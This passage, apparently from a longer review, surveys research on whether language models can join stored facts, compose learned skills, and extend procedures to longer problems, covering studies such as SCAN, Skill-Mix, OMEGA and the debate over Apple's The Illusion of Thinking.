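- when only the first fact was new and the second came from pretraining. For example, the model learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to say who created that person's favourite language.

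When both facts appear in the same document, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model joined them. If "Showing" regularly comes after "Russ" in a document, training can link the two directly, without the fact about Hay, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. The third arrangement gives much better evidence, because no fine-tuning document mentioned Scala's creator and no earlier text mentioned the invented person. The model answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly, compared with about 65 percent when the question named the language or other real entity directly. This suggests that the model could join two facts without writing out intermediate steps, but did not do so on most questions.

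### Why stored facts fail to join

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the models fail because the network represents Hay in one way when it is about to produce the name and in another when it has just read it. There is evidence against another explanation, that Hay's birthplace is stored in layers the computation has already passed by the time the model finds Hay. Facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, but the models scored at chance. The researchers also forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and this didn't help.

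Experiments on small networks support this idea. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added training items in which the model only had to repeat the bridge, as in "Hay → Hay". Models that had failed on unseen two-hop questions then answered them almost perfectly in the simplest version of the task. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such items are necessary in one simplified setting. But accuracy fell as each starting entity took part in more chains, and Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests that the models had formed a direct link from the first entity to the answer, which gives the right answer without taking two steps.

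Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models on single facts and on two-hop questions made from some of them. The models could answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had been the second step of other questions, even if its first fact had only appeared alone. They failed if the second fact had only appeared alone. A looped architecture fixed this. It sends the activations through the same layers twice, so the second pass can use the same stored facts as the first.

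The most direct evidence comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi fine-tuned pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, then asked questions that depended on those facts, such as who was the head of state of that person's country. The three smaller models nearly always recalled the new fact but answered only 30 percent of these two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 percent of the equivalent questions about the original facts before fine-tuning.

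While the model was answering, Shi then inserted new activations at the phrase that described the person's country. These were the activations that the original model produces when it processes the word "Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55 percent. The original model had scored 51 percent with its own facts. Inserting an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20 percent. The model could therefore still get from Japan to its head of state, but fine-tuning had trained it to output "Japan" without producing the internal state needed for that second step. When Shi added that state as a training target, accuracy on the main test rose from 30 to 71 percent.

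Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, reached a similar diagnosis by moving activations between layers, which corrected many failed answers. In Shi's tests, though, the second fact always came from pretraining, so the results explain why models struggle to combine a new fact with an old one, but not necessarily why they fail to combine two new facts at all.

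The largest models of 2026 are much better at joining facts they learned in ordinary training. In one informal test, GPT-6 Astra had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. It was right in all 20 attempts without writing any reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was right in six. The test did not show whether Astra could join two facts it had learned separately by fine-tuning.

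### Inferring a fact that no document states

The experiments so far test deduction from one or two statements. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer something implied only by many documents together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". Each mystery place had about 5,000 examples, with some noise in the distances, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away.

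When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 percent of the time on average. They also assigned a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training example had mentioned food or identified any of the labelled cities.

In another task, each function had a meaningless name of six random letters. The training data never defined the function and only gave its outputs for particular inputs, such as 6 for an input of 19 if the function divided by three and rounded down. The models could often write a correct definition of the function, and could also work backwards from an output to an input. They even learned a function that added 883, which they are unlikely to have seen as a standard exercise. But they struggled with more complicated functions. When they had to apply one learned function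 to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though the training data included such combinations of other functions.

Reversal may have worked here but not for Uriah Hawthorne because, as Treutlein and colleagues suggest, the models had already learned to invert simple functions. Once a model has identified a function as "add 14", it can use what it has learned about subtraction. A model that links City 50337 to Paris can likewise use everything it has stored about Paris, and the link is a much shorter description of the data than a list of 5,000 distances. Pretraining could not help in the same way with Hawthorne and his composition, because both were new to the model.

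Models can also infer too much. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave more generally as if it lived in that century.

### Sound inferences and false ones

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that good and bad inferences of this kind have the same cause. They taught five models where some invented people lived and which languages they spoke. For example, everyone in Paris spoke French. The models then learned only that Raul lived in Paris, and had to predict his language. In other versions, the pairing was arbitrary, so people in Paris might all program in Java.

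Huang and colleagues ranked the correct answer among ten candidates by probability, with 0 as the top rank. A model that put the five candidates of the right type first, but in random order, would average 2. For real pairs of cities and languages, the five models averaged between 0.00 and 0.13. For the four kinds of arbitrary pairing, 17 of the 20 averages were below 2, so the models usually learned these associations too, though less well. One exception was Qwen-2-7B, which averaged 4.55 when the cities were paired with the wrong languages. As few as four examples per group could be enough for a model to learn an association.

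To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a one-layer network in which two matrices, W_O and W_V, turn what the network reads into an answer. They showed that training favours solutions with a small nuclear norm,

‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …, where W = W_O W_Vᵀ.

The σs are the singular values of W, which measure the strength of the separate patterns in it. One pattern shared by everyone in Paris needs less total strength than a separate pattern for each person, so training favours the shared pattern and the network extends it to Raul. The total is the same whether the pattern leads to French or to Java. When a single matrix replaced the two, training no longer favoured the shared pattern and the network stopped making the inference.

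"Hallucination" is a slightly harsh word for the Java answer, because every Parisian in the training data whose programming language was known used Java. Java was a reasonable guess from that data alone, and only background knowledge suggests that the pattern is a coincidence. But an experimenter who tested only Paris and French might conclude that the model understood why residents speak the local language, when a simple association would give the same answer. Testing arbitrary pairings as well, such as Paris and Java, helps to control for this.

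### The same facts in the prompt

A model that fails these tests may be unable to make the inference at all, or only unable to make it from facts stored in its parameters. To separate these explanations, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or put the same facts in its prompt. In both cases they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so it could not write out its reasoning.

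Berglund and colleagues tested a model on reversed questions about invented celebrities. It scored close to 100 percent when the facts were in the prompt and close to zero when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. Random guessing among the four possible names would have scored 25 percent. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to infer the reversed facts.

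The gap was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of facts about 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results on reversals and on syllogisms (if all gruds are abmes and all abmes are rony, then all gruds are rony). It helped very little when the model was given only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

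They also gave a language model the training documents in its prompt, had it write down what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often matched or outperformed the one with the facts in its prompt. The information in the conclusions was already in the documents, but training on the documents alone had not made it available in the form the questions required.

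Putting information in the prompt does not always work better than fine-tuning. In Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, GPT-3.5 did worse with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning, although the prompt had at most 200 examples and the fine-tuning data had thousands. Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments used only one model, so the size of the gap may differ in other models.

The same model can draw an inference from facts in its prompt and fail to draw it from facts it has stored. Failures like the reversal curse are therefore partly failures of access, and they don't show that a model lacks the relevant procedure. Putting the facts in the prompt improved the answers, which meets the standard for a performance explanation. But access matters too, because a person who knows who wrote a piece of music can normally use that knowledge in either direction without being told it again. A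 tester who finds such a failure should repeat the question with the facts in the prompt. If the model still gets it wrong, storage is not the only problem.

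## Asking for new combinations of known skills

Joining two stored facts is a special case of compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts or skills that a model has learned separately or in other combinations. To test for it, an experimenter keeps certain combinations of skills out of the training data, checks that the model has each skill, and then asks for the withheld combinations.

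### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, that neural networks could not explain how people think. They based their argument on a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl also seems able to think that the girl loves John.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think one thought can also think the thoughts that rearrange its parts.
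2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain why it has to be so.
3. The explanation is that thoughts have a structure like that of sentences, with parts that keep their meaning when they move, and that mental processes depend on this structure.
4. A neural network either lacks such structure or has it only because it imitates a system that manipulates symbols.

If so, neural networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely describe the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

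The best-known reply, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, is aimed at the fourth premise. Let the vectors **a** and **p** stand for the roles of lover and loved one, and let **j** and **g** stand for John and the girl. A network can represent "John loves the girl" as

**a** ⊗ **j** + **p** ⊗ **g**,

where ⊗ makes a table of the products of every entry in one vector with every entry in the other. Swapping John and the girl gives a different sum. If **a** and **p** are at right angles and have length 1, multiplying the sum by **a** gives back **j**, so the network can recover who does the loving even though no single unit in it stands for John.

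Others responded to the second premise by arguing that a network could become systematic by learning from a language full of recombinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's side answered that such a network could just as well have learned not to be systematic, and that a theory of the mind should rule that out. This is a fair demand on a theory of human thought. But a language model can learn a procedure even if its design doesn't guarantee that it will, so we need experiments to find out whether it has.

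### Jumping left twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed such an experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, consists of about 20,000 commands that a network must translate into actions. "Walk left twice", for example, becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". Networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands translated over 99 percent of the rest correctly.

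Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing "jump" from the training data, except "jump" on its own. One of the withheld commands was "jump left twice after walk". "After" means the second part is done first, "left" puts a left turn before the action, and "twice" repeats the pair, so the answer is "walk, turn left, jump, turn left, jump". The network had seen "after", "left" and "twice" used with other verbs. A person who learns a new verb can immediately understand it when it is followed by "twice", but the best network got only about 1 percent of the withheld commands right.

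It did far better, getting about 90 percent right, when the withheld combinations were those of "turn left". Lake and Baroni suggested this was because turning left is also part of the answer to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had practised it in many settings. When a few dozen combinations with "jump" were added to the training data, the network also got most of the others right.

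In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni showed that a different kind of training could produce the missing ability. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a long series of puzzles. Each puzzle gave the words new meanings, showed some examples, and asked the network to interpret new combinations. Memorising the meanings didn't help because they changed from puzzle to puzzle. The trained network made errors on fewer than 1 percent of the "jump" commands, but it still failed when the answer had to be longer than those it had practised. A standard architecture can therefore learn to combine known words in new ways, though this one did so after extensive practice at that skill.

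### Counting the combinations

Nobody can withhold combinations from a large language model that someone else has already trained. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) relies on counting instead. The test asks a model for a short text on a given topic that displays several skills, such as a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical argument, chosen at random from a list of about 100. The number of ways to choose five skills from 100 is

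(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520.

With 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion different five-skill requests. GPT-4 met some of them, and Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that it was doing more than repeating its training text.

The number of combinations does not settle the matter by itself. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens, which is more than 7.5 billion. The argument also needs the skills to be rare and to occur independently of one another. Suppose each skill appears in one passage in 100 and the topic in one in 1,000. The expected number of passages with all five skills and the topic is then

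10¹¹ × (1/100)⁵ × 1/1,000 = 0.01,

so the model has almost certainly never seen the combination. If each skill appears in one passage in 20, the expected number is 31. Skills that tend to occur together, as rhetorical tricks do in political speeches, would raise it further.

A new combination of five skills contains smaller combinations that are not new. The skills form only 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a large training set probably includes most of them. GPT-4 could have joined a familiar pair to a familiar triple. Its successes are good evidence that it wasn't copying whole passages, but they don't show that it could combine skills it had only seen separately in training.

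### Inventing the skills

Experimenters can control what a model has seen by inventing the skills themselves. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated letters that are next to each other, which turns "book" into "bok". Another adds a reversed copy to the end, which turns "bok" into "bokkob". In the opposite order, the same two functions turn "book" into "bookkoob" and then "bokob", so the model has to apply the functions in the right order as well as know what each one does.

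Llama 3.1 8B first learned all 25 functions one at a time. Yuan and colleagues showed it each definition, kept its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definition removed. They then split the functions into two groups, using one for a second stage of training and the other for the test. The model had therefore only ever used the test functions alone, as with "jump" in SCAN.

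The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three versions of the second stage. The last version, rejection fine-tuning, trains a model to predict the text of its own correct answers.

| Second stage | One function | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | 27–30 | 15 |
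| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |

Training on pairs of functions led to some success on deeper nesting, but only with reinforcement learning. Accuracy still fell faster than it would if errors on each function were independent. Under that assumption, a score of 64 percent on pairs implies 80 percent accuracy per function, which would give 51 percent on three functions and 41 percent on four. The faster drop may occur because some functions lengthen the string and make later steps harder, or because the model loses track of the nesting.

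Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of error the model made. Without it, over half the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the composition, for instance by applying only one function, and most of the rest misread the nesting. With it, the model stopped ignoring the composition, and its most common error was a mistake within one function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, a 2025 paper about models that see examples only in the prompt, also finds that recognising the composition and matching each skill to its step are crucial.

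The practice also helped with Countdown, a task in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers with the four basic operations. A version of Llama that had been fine-tuned on basic Countdown skills as well solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on strings that included pairs, but no Countdown puzzles, it solved 35 percent. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

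### A new skill or a more frequent one?

Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers that it could already give. They often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts will almost always solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. So if training had only made occasional successes more frequent, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts grows. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for five nested functions, where the advantage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

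Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, report a similar result for simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B could find short, valid solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. They also watched such solutions form in a smaller model whose training they fully controlled. During training, the model first became more reliable at the individual steps, then merged several steps into one and reused the result. Whether this happened depended on how pretraining had organised the steps.

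Composition may still not have been entirely new to Llama. Its pretraining data surely included computer code, where nested function calls are common. The first stage of the experiment then trained it on single functions, and practice on pairs may have partly undone a habit which that stage had created.

### Polynomials and bouncing balls

In mathematics, training on separate skills helped much less with problems that combined them. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of problem at a time and tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose greatly, for example by almost 70 percentage points from 13 percent on problems about rotating polygons. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by a few points or not at all.

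One combination that did not improve joined finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers with finding the roots of a polynomial, the values at which it equals zero. A test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as

(x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4),

so the answer is x² + 1. But x² + 1 is never zero for a real number x. A model that looked for real roots, as in the example training problem, would find 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and −2 for the second, and would conclude that they had nothing in common. It needs the further idea that polynomials have factors much as whole numbers do. This difficulty is deliberate, because the *OMEGA* team wanted problems that a model could not solve by using one skill and then the other.

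Yuan and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the training in *OMEGA* never rewarded composition. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as *OMEGA*, also trained only on separate skills and found strong composition. In this study, Qwen3-4B wrote programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The training set had 1,000 problems from each of six families, such as those with a rotating container, a moving container or gravity. On unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, the share of programs that passed every test rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent.

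*RL Grokking Recipe* proposes that the programs compose structurally, by merging pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems compose strategically, by requiring new steps of reasoning. For example, gravity changes the ball's speed and a moving container changes the position of the walls, so one program can include the code for both with few changes. The same model still scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution, such as those with a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

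This explanation fits the polynomial example well, but neither study isolated it. The studies used different base models and amounts of training, and their models had learned the component skills to different degrees. In *OMEGA*, accuracy on one skill, matching patterns of letters, reached only 22 percent after training. A better test would use one model and one subject, train every skill to the same accuracy, and compare combinations that need only chaining with combinations that need a new idea.

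### Whether the model needs examples of composition first

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to compose skills but not create that ability. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B an arithmetic with 11 numbers, all given unfamiliar names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. In a composed problem, the answer to one part became an input to the next.

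Fine-tuning included two-part problems for one version of the model, but only the separate kinds of problem for another. Both versions were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this appears to conflict with the string experiment.

How often each model earns a reward may help reconcile the two results. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they all fail. The string model practised on pairs, which it could already solve occasionally. If it succeeded 15 percent of the time, 16 attempts would include at least one success 93 percent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁶). Krishnamurthy and colleagues' second model went straight to problems with at least three parts. If it succeeded once in 1,000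 attempts, a group of eight would include at least one success less than 1 percent of the time. Their examples of two-part problems may have mattered because they made the first successes possible. Reinforcement learning on two-part problems without such examples would test this.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, draw a more sceptical conclusion from small programs that transform coloured grids. When a model had been fine-tuned on single operations, reinforcement learning produced no successes on two-step programs. Fine-tuning on two-step examples led to successes, but only if no single operation could do the same job as the two steps. Flipping a grid from left to right and then from top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which was one of the single operations, so a model can learn from that example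 without composing anything.

When Ma and Anand excluded such shortcuts from both the programs and the sample grids, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3 percent of new two-step problems within 64 attempts. With examples that had shortcuts, it solved 0.6 percent. Up to 250 good examples raised the success rate to 33.6 percent, and the successes covered 139 different pairs of operations, which is hard to explain as memorised pairs. Reinforcement learning then added only about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, unlike in the string experiment. The same shortcuts can also make a test invalid, because a model can solve a problem meant to combine skills by using only one.

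In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions that required both facts it had learned about invented people and facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on these questions generalised well only if the model had first learned to use each source separately.

After fine-tuning on the mixed questions, accuracy was 90 percent on familiar sequences of relations, 76 percent on new sequences of familiar relations, and 18 percent on sequences that included a relation absent from the training questions. A new sequence might ask for the job of someone's spouse when the training questions had used "job" and "spouse" only in other sequences. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that this fine-tuning leads to memorisation, because accuracy fell from 90 to 18 percent. But the 76 percent accuracy shows a fair degree of composition, and the 18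 percent reflects the difficulty of using a relation that the model had not practised during fine-tuning.

### Coverage

A model may have mastered a skill only in the situations its training covered, and combining skills can create new ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists and other data structures. In a single-step problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

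Training Qwen3-4B on composed problems improved its performance on them and usually helped about as much with single steps as training on single steps did. Training on single steps often failed to help with composed problems. He and colleagues gave both versions the same number of training updates, so the version trained on composed problems practised more operations. That extra practice cannot fully explain the difference, because on the hardest task, which required merging the results of separate calculations, every version was nearly perfect at the single steps, yet the accuracy of the version trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the composed problems grew.

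He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a composed problem:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the average error rate on single-step training problems, and C measures how poorly those problems cover the situations that arise in a composed problem. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the number of times a situation is expected to occur in a composed problem to its share of the single-step training data.

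Suppose every composed problem passes once through a situation that makes up 1 percent of the single-step data, and no other situation has a higher ratio. Then C = 1/0.01 = 100. If the model is right on 99.5 percent of single steps, ε = 0.005 and the bound is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. In the worst case, all the errors fall in the rare situation, so the model fails half the composed problems. Even with perfectly matched data, C is at least the number of steps, because each step is another chance for an error.

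It is easier to infer skill at single steps from success on composed problems than the other way around. If a mistake in the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model can't make first-step mistakes more often than it fails whole problems, so a model that does well on composed problems must also do well on their first steps.

Coverage explains why SCAN's networks could handle new commands with "turn left" but not with "jump". It may also explain why training on separate families was enough for the bouncing balls. Every bouncing-ball program has to combine walls, collisions and the passage of time, so even the "single-skill" problems gave practice in combining parts. But a model doesn't always need to see every part in combination, since Llama composed string functions that it had only used alone. Coverage is not always sufficient either, according to work by Chang and colleagues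 that He and colleagues cite.

### New combinations of the same length

A problem with three nested functions is both a new combination and longer than a problem with two. A model could therefore do better on it by continuing a familiar routine for longer, without getting better at combining parts in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these explanations using Countdown puzzles. They kept the number of inputs fixed and changed the form of the solution, treating 8/4 + 3 and 9/3 + 1 as instances of one pattern, A/B + C.

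They removed this pattern and all its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D, from the training puzzles. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B could write expressions of these forms but very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle. After reinforcement learning on three- and four-number puzzles with other patterns, it solved puzzles with the withheld patterns, starting with the three-number one. Puzzle length cannot explain this, because the training included puzzles of the same length.

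The separation may not be perfect, because some puzzles have several solutions. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 6 and the target is 6, both 6 × (3 − 2) and 6/2 + 3 are correct. Unless Park and colleagues excluded every such puzzle, training could sometimes have rewarded the withheld pattern.

Some forms were also harder than others with the same number of inputs. The table shows how often a model's four-number expressions were correct when their last operation was division.

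| Form | Example | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | (A × B − C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One on the left, three on the right | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last form to planning, because the model has to commit to dividing A by something before it writes the complicated part. But the gap between the last two forms is large only in the smallest model. When the last operation was subtraction, the 7B model did slightly better with the complicated part second (86 percent) than first (84 percent). Balanced expressions had a more consistent advantage across the three models. They need fewer operations in sequence because their two halves do not depend on each other.

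## Asking for longer and deeper problems

Park and colleagues held the length of their puzzles fixed and changed how the parts combined. The opposite test keeps the method the same and makes the problem longer. Length generalisation means solving problems with more steps or longer inputs than those seen in training. Column addition, for example, works on numbers of any length. A model could instead memorise the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but it could not do so for the about 8 × 10⁷⁹ pairs of forty-digit numbers. If a model trained only on short numbers can reliably add long ones, it has very probably learned a procedure.

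Failure is harder to interpret, because a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake and the answer may take more text than the model will write. Most disputes about problem length are over whether one of these explains a failure.

### Early results with multiplication and addition

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59 percent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplications. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had been trained on but failed almost completely on larger ones. Correct answers were more common when the intermediate calculations had appeared in the training data. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of each problem to pieces they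 had seen, rather than following a systematic method.

Transformers do extend some methods to longer inputs. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program solves the task at every length. The program must be written in a small language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can carry out. Such a program exists for copying a list without repeated items, and small transformers trained on short lists of this kind could copy longer ones. Transformers trained on lists with repeats had much more difficulty copying longer ones.

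Ordinary addition is also hard by this standard, because a model writes the leftmost digit first and that digit can depend on all the others. For example, 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000. Models generalised to longer sums much better when they wrote the units first and labels showed which digits belonged to the same column. A model can therefore fail on long sums because of the format, even if it could learn a general method in another format.

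### Small errors over many steps

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The usual procedure for n discs is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

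If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of making t moves without an error is pᵗ. The table shows this chance, in percent, for three values of p.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
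| 9 | 511 | 0.6 | 60 | 95 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0 | 2 | 66 |

A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99 percent of the time is as accurate on the last move as on the first. But its chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from 73 percent with five discs (31 moves) to under 1 percent with nine (511 moves). On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse. Such a collapse is therefore not enough to show that a model has no procedure, or that its procedure stops working at a certain size.

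Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With an even chance of success, a model can complete a task of H = 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long, although a test of single steps would hardly show the improvement. A model that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes can likewise complete tasks about ten times as long as one that corrects none.

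If models fail on long problems only because slips accumulate, accuracy on short puzzles should predict accuracy on long ones, and the first 50 moves should be equally reliable whether the solution takes 100 moves or 1,000. If a model goes wrong earlier on longer problems, something else is contributing to the failure.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

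- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row have to change places by sliding or jumping into a single gap;
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too;
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer, collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, and checked every move with a simulator. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek matched or beat the reasoning versions. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning versions did better, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, though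 most had plenty of tokens left.

In a further experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, so the models should only have had to follow it. They still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

The experiment is more informative for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, the other puzzle tested. The algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi specifies every move, whereas the one for Checker Jumping tries possible moves in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

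### Objections and replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models were given a score of zero on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they reply that most of their models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

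Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. The first version of the comment assumed that a model would write out its whole list of moves again after every step, which would limit it to six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version allows ten tokens for each move and puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen now suggests that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

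That may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move came well before any limit. It typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten discs, and around move 40 of 255 with eight. A model that merely abbreviated its answer would stop early without making a wrong move.

Slips accumulating at a constant rate would not explain these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which requires roughly 99.9 percent accuracy per move. At that rate, it would usually have made hundreds of correct moves in the ten-disc puzzle before its first error. A first error near move 100 is what a model with 99 percent accuracy would produce on average, so its moves must have been less reliable in the larger puzzle from early on. Each move may be harder when there are more discs to track, or the model may work less carefully on a puzzle that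 it starts to abandon.

Shojaee and colleagues give a different reply to the argument about slips. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so in a long answer it will sometimes pick a poor one. They removed this randomness by making DeepSeek R1 always choose the most probable token. The model still collapsed, and slightly earlier, at eight discs. With random choice, it had solved 18.2 percent of puzzles of that size. This shows that random choice is not the cause. It doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong, and one wrong token can make a long answer fail.

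The last objection was that the models knew the solution but could not write it all out. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They are right that writing such a famous program is weak evidence of problem-solving. But their own experiment, which gave the models the algorithm in the prompt, also suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it.

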